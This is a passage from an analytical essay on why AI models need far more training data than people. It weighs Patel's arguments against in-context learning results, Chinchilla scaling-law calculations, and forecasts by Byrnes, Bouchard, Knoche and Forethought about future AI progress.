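Patel has another argument, which doesn't depend on how we count evolution. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he supposes for the sake of argument that pretraining only catches a model up with what evolution gave us. The pretrained model should then learn further skills about as easily as an educated person does. But Patel thinks a model needs a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while an educated person doesn't.

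Patel's evidence comes from the companies that sell training data. Mercor and Surge recruit experts to produce examples for AI developers, and they advertise for specialists in turning old documents into polished Word files. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

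This is a better comparison than the one between a newborn and a network with random weights, because here both learners have already learned a great deal. But job listings only show how much data companies buy, which may be more than a model needs to reach a given standard. A company that sells a model to millions of customers may want it to handle every unusual Word file, whereas an office worker only has to handle the files that turn up.

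The number of attempts a model needs also depends on the feedback it gets. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a score of right or wrong carries only about 0.08 bits of information on average. A hundred attempts provide about 8 bits, roughly as much as two tokens of text. A student who reads a worked solution gets far more than that from a single problem. Part of the difference between models and people therefore comes from how developers teach the model, and a person who got only right-or-wrong scores would also learn slowly.

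The best reply to Patel is that pretrained models can learn a lot from a single document. A model that reads the manual for unfamiliar software can often use the software correctly straight away. Gemini 1.5 Pro's translations into Kalamang are another example. On tasks like these, models learning in context can be about as data-efficient as educated adults.

But reading a manual is only the start of learning a skill. After six months in a job, people do the work better because they remember which customers complain and which shortcuts cause trouble. A model keeps what it learned from the manual only while the manual or notes on it remain in its context.

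Developers can instead train the model on the document, but it may learn less that way than from reading the document in its context. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, including that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give his name than a random one. Models could answer the reversed question when the same kind of fact was in their context.

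In 2024, Zitong Yang and colleagues found a way to store more in a model's weights. Training a model directly on a collection of books and articles, about 1.3 million tokens in total, didn't improve its answers to questions about them. The researchers then had another model write about 455 million tokens of new text, 350 times as much, on the people, things and ideas in the originals. Training on this text raised accuracy from about 39% to 56% on multiple-choice questions with four options. So the originals contained enough information for the model to learn from, but ordinary training didn't extract it.

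Whether this is data-efficient depends on whether the generated text counts as data. The model needed only 1.3 million tokens from human writers, but it had to train on hundreds of millions. People may do something similar when they think about what they have read, though they probably don't go over it 350 times.

Patel's argument is therefore stronger for lasting skills than for quick adaptation. More pretraining data might improve both, but today's models have already trained on far more text than any educated person has read, and they still don't turn experience into lasting skill as well as people do. If evolution explains this difference, it is probably because it gave the brain a better way to store what it learns rather than more facts.

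### Would a bigger network need less data?

The brain has around 60 synapses for every weight in DeepSeek's larger model. Larger networks generally learn more from the same amount of text, so perhaps people need less data because their brains are bigger. Patel rejects this explanation, saying that even a model with infinitely many weights would still need about a tenth as much data.

We can check this with a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, in a paper on a model called Chinchilla:

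L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error per token, N is its number of weights and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra error from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited data. The researchers estimated the constants E, A, B, α and β from several hundred training runs.

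Training takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget a developer who doubles the number of weights has to halve the number of tokens. The error is lowest when a slightly larger network would reduce the network term by exactly as much as the lost tokens would increase the data term. At this compute-optimal point,

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The network term is therefore β/α times as large as the data term, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let the number of weights grow without limit. The network term disappears, so the data term can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without increasing the total error. Because the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the number of tokens can shrink by a factor of

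(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, which gives a factor of about 8.5. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from the original paper's graphs and found that the published formula didn't fit the data. The software that searched for the best constants had stopped too soon. Margins of error as narrow as the original paper's would have required over 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected estimates are about 0.35 for α and 0.37 for β, which give a factor of about 7.

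A brain-sized network would save less data than an infinite one. Under the 2022 constants, increasing a compute-optimal model from 1.6 trillion weights to 100 trillion would reduce the data it needs by a factor of 5.6, which is very little compared with the 165,000-fold gap.

Patel adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. This is true of the two published estimates but not in general. If α and β were both 0.1, the factor would be 2^10, or 1,024. A factor of 165,000 would require both to be about 0.058, roughly a fifth of the 2022 value of β. Researchers find the constants by trying thousands of initial guesses and keeping the best fit, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes. Different sets of constants can fit the same training runs almost equally well, but an error this large seems unlikely within the range of models that researchers have tested.

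The amount of data saved by adding weights also depends on the starting model. Companies often train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so most of its avoidable error comes from its small size. Unlimited weights would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 55 with the 2022 constants and about 170 with the 2024 ones. Brain size could therefore explain more than Patel's factor of ten in the gap between people and small models, but still not most of the gap.

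The formula may also be wrong to add the effects of size and data separately. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which they interact. In one collection of training runs, this law's errors in predicting the results of larger networks were about a third as large as the formula's, although a variant of the Chinchilla formula did better in one test of more distant predictions. An interaction needn't make size more valuable. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a law with an interaction in 2020, and the same calculation with that law gives a factor of only about 2.4.

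Applying any of these formulas to a brain is much more doubtful, because a synapse isn't simply a weight. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, though much of what they imitated may not matter for thinking. Sutskever allows that neurons may do more computation than we suppose. If so, counting synapses would understate the size of the brain.

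The formula uses error in predicting the next token, which is also the wrong measure for people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues reported in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. A person with 200 million words of experience doesn't match a model trained on trillions of tokens by this measure, so we can't compare how much data each needed to reach the same error. People are better at other things that the formula doesn't measure, such as noticing that a plan won't work.

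The constants also depend on the training method and the text. Developers trained these models from random weights, mostly in a single pass through the data. A learner with a different learning rule or a useful starting state might follow a different curve, as Patel believes people do. The formula can't show which of these differences is responsible, only that making today's models bigger while training them the same way is very unlikely to close the gap.

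### What people infer about AI progress

Gu reasons in *More learning, less data* that because people learn from so much less text than current models do, there must be some more data-efficient learning algorithm, objective or architecture. The brain proves that data-efficient learning is possible, but not that such a learner would be cheap to run on computer chips or that anyone will discover one soon.

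Byrnes expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning a system as capable and as fast as a brilliant person, to need very little computation. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC of the time could run one. His estimate assumes that researchers already know how to build an AGI and have spent a few years making it more efficient. He has since guessed that training one might take a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. One of his reasons resembles Sutskever's argument. People invented science, computers and rockets with a brain that did not evolve for any of them, so he thinks the brain must contain a fairly simple and very general learning algorithm.

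That reasoning supports the existence of a general algorithm better than it supports Byrnes's estimate that a gaming PC could run one. The graphics card he had in mind has 24 gigabytes of memory. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 4,000 times as much. His estimate could still be right if most synapses do little that a computer would need to copy, but the data gap isn't evidence that they do.

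Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, draws a far more pessimistic conclusion about AI from the same gap. The essay compares professional StarCraft II players with AlphaStar, which copied human games and then played against itself for what Bouchard puts at 60,000 years. Even if a professional had played for sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35, that would be only 23 years, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much practice. (Knoche estimates its self-play at 13,300 years, which would reduce the ratio to about 570.)

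Bouchard argues that developers can't make up for such slow learning with more data. For many skills the data don't exist. Psychotherapy sessions, for example, are private, so very few are recorded. Other skills keep changing, as when StarCraft players invent new tactics, and a slow learner is always out of date. These are good reasons to think that data efficiency matters, though in-context learning gives today's models a way to adapt that AlphaStar didn't have.

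The forecast is harder to defend. Bouchard gives AGI a chance of less than one in a thousand by the end of 2032, partly because models can't yet learn from video as they learn from text. But Bouchard also says that nobody knows when researchers will solve that problem. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, which lists data efficiency as one of those problems, likewise calls progress in basic science hard to predict. If nobody can predict when the solutions will come, it's difficult to be 99.9% sure they won't come within seven years.

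Knoche thinks researchers already have most of the parts they need. They could train models to simulate the results of their actions, replay old experiences, write their own practice material and keep learning after release. Dreamer 4, a 2025 program from Google DeepMind, learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training. It practiced mostly inside a simulation it had learned from the recordings. This result also counts against Bouchard's claim about video, at least for a single game.

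Text offers similar opportunities. Training on the same text four times can be almost as good as training on four times as much text. In 2025 Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to those in its own training data, then used the new documents for further training. This gave up to about 60% of the benefit they got from 20 times as much original text. Most of these methods save data by using more computation, so Knoche sees no reason to expect human-level AI from a gaming PC.

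But nobody has combined these methods into a model that learns as much as an eighteen-year-old from an eighteen-year-old's experience. The demonstrations so far either involve one game or reduce the data needed by far less than the gap between people and models. Knoche may be right that the remaining work is mostly engineering, but Byrnes can fairly reply that the results would look much the same if an idea were still missing.

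Slow learning might not prevent rapid progress in AI. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* considers a future in which AI systems do AI research and each generation builds a better one. The first systems to match human researchers would probably be less data-efficient than people, but they would think faster and be much more numerous. Eventually AI systems would have no better human examples to learn from, which might make every step take 50% longer. Steps that would otherwise have taken twelve, six and three months would then take eighteen, nine and four and a half, so progress would still accelerate. This depends on the slowdown staying about the same at every step. If each new generation needed much more data than the last, and some of it had to come from slow real-world experiments, progress might not accelerate.
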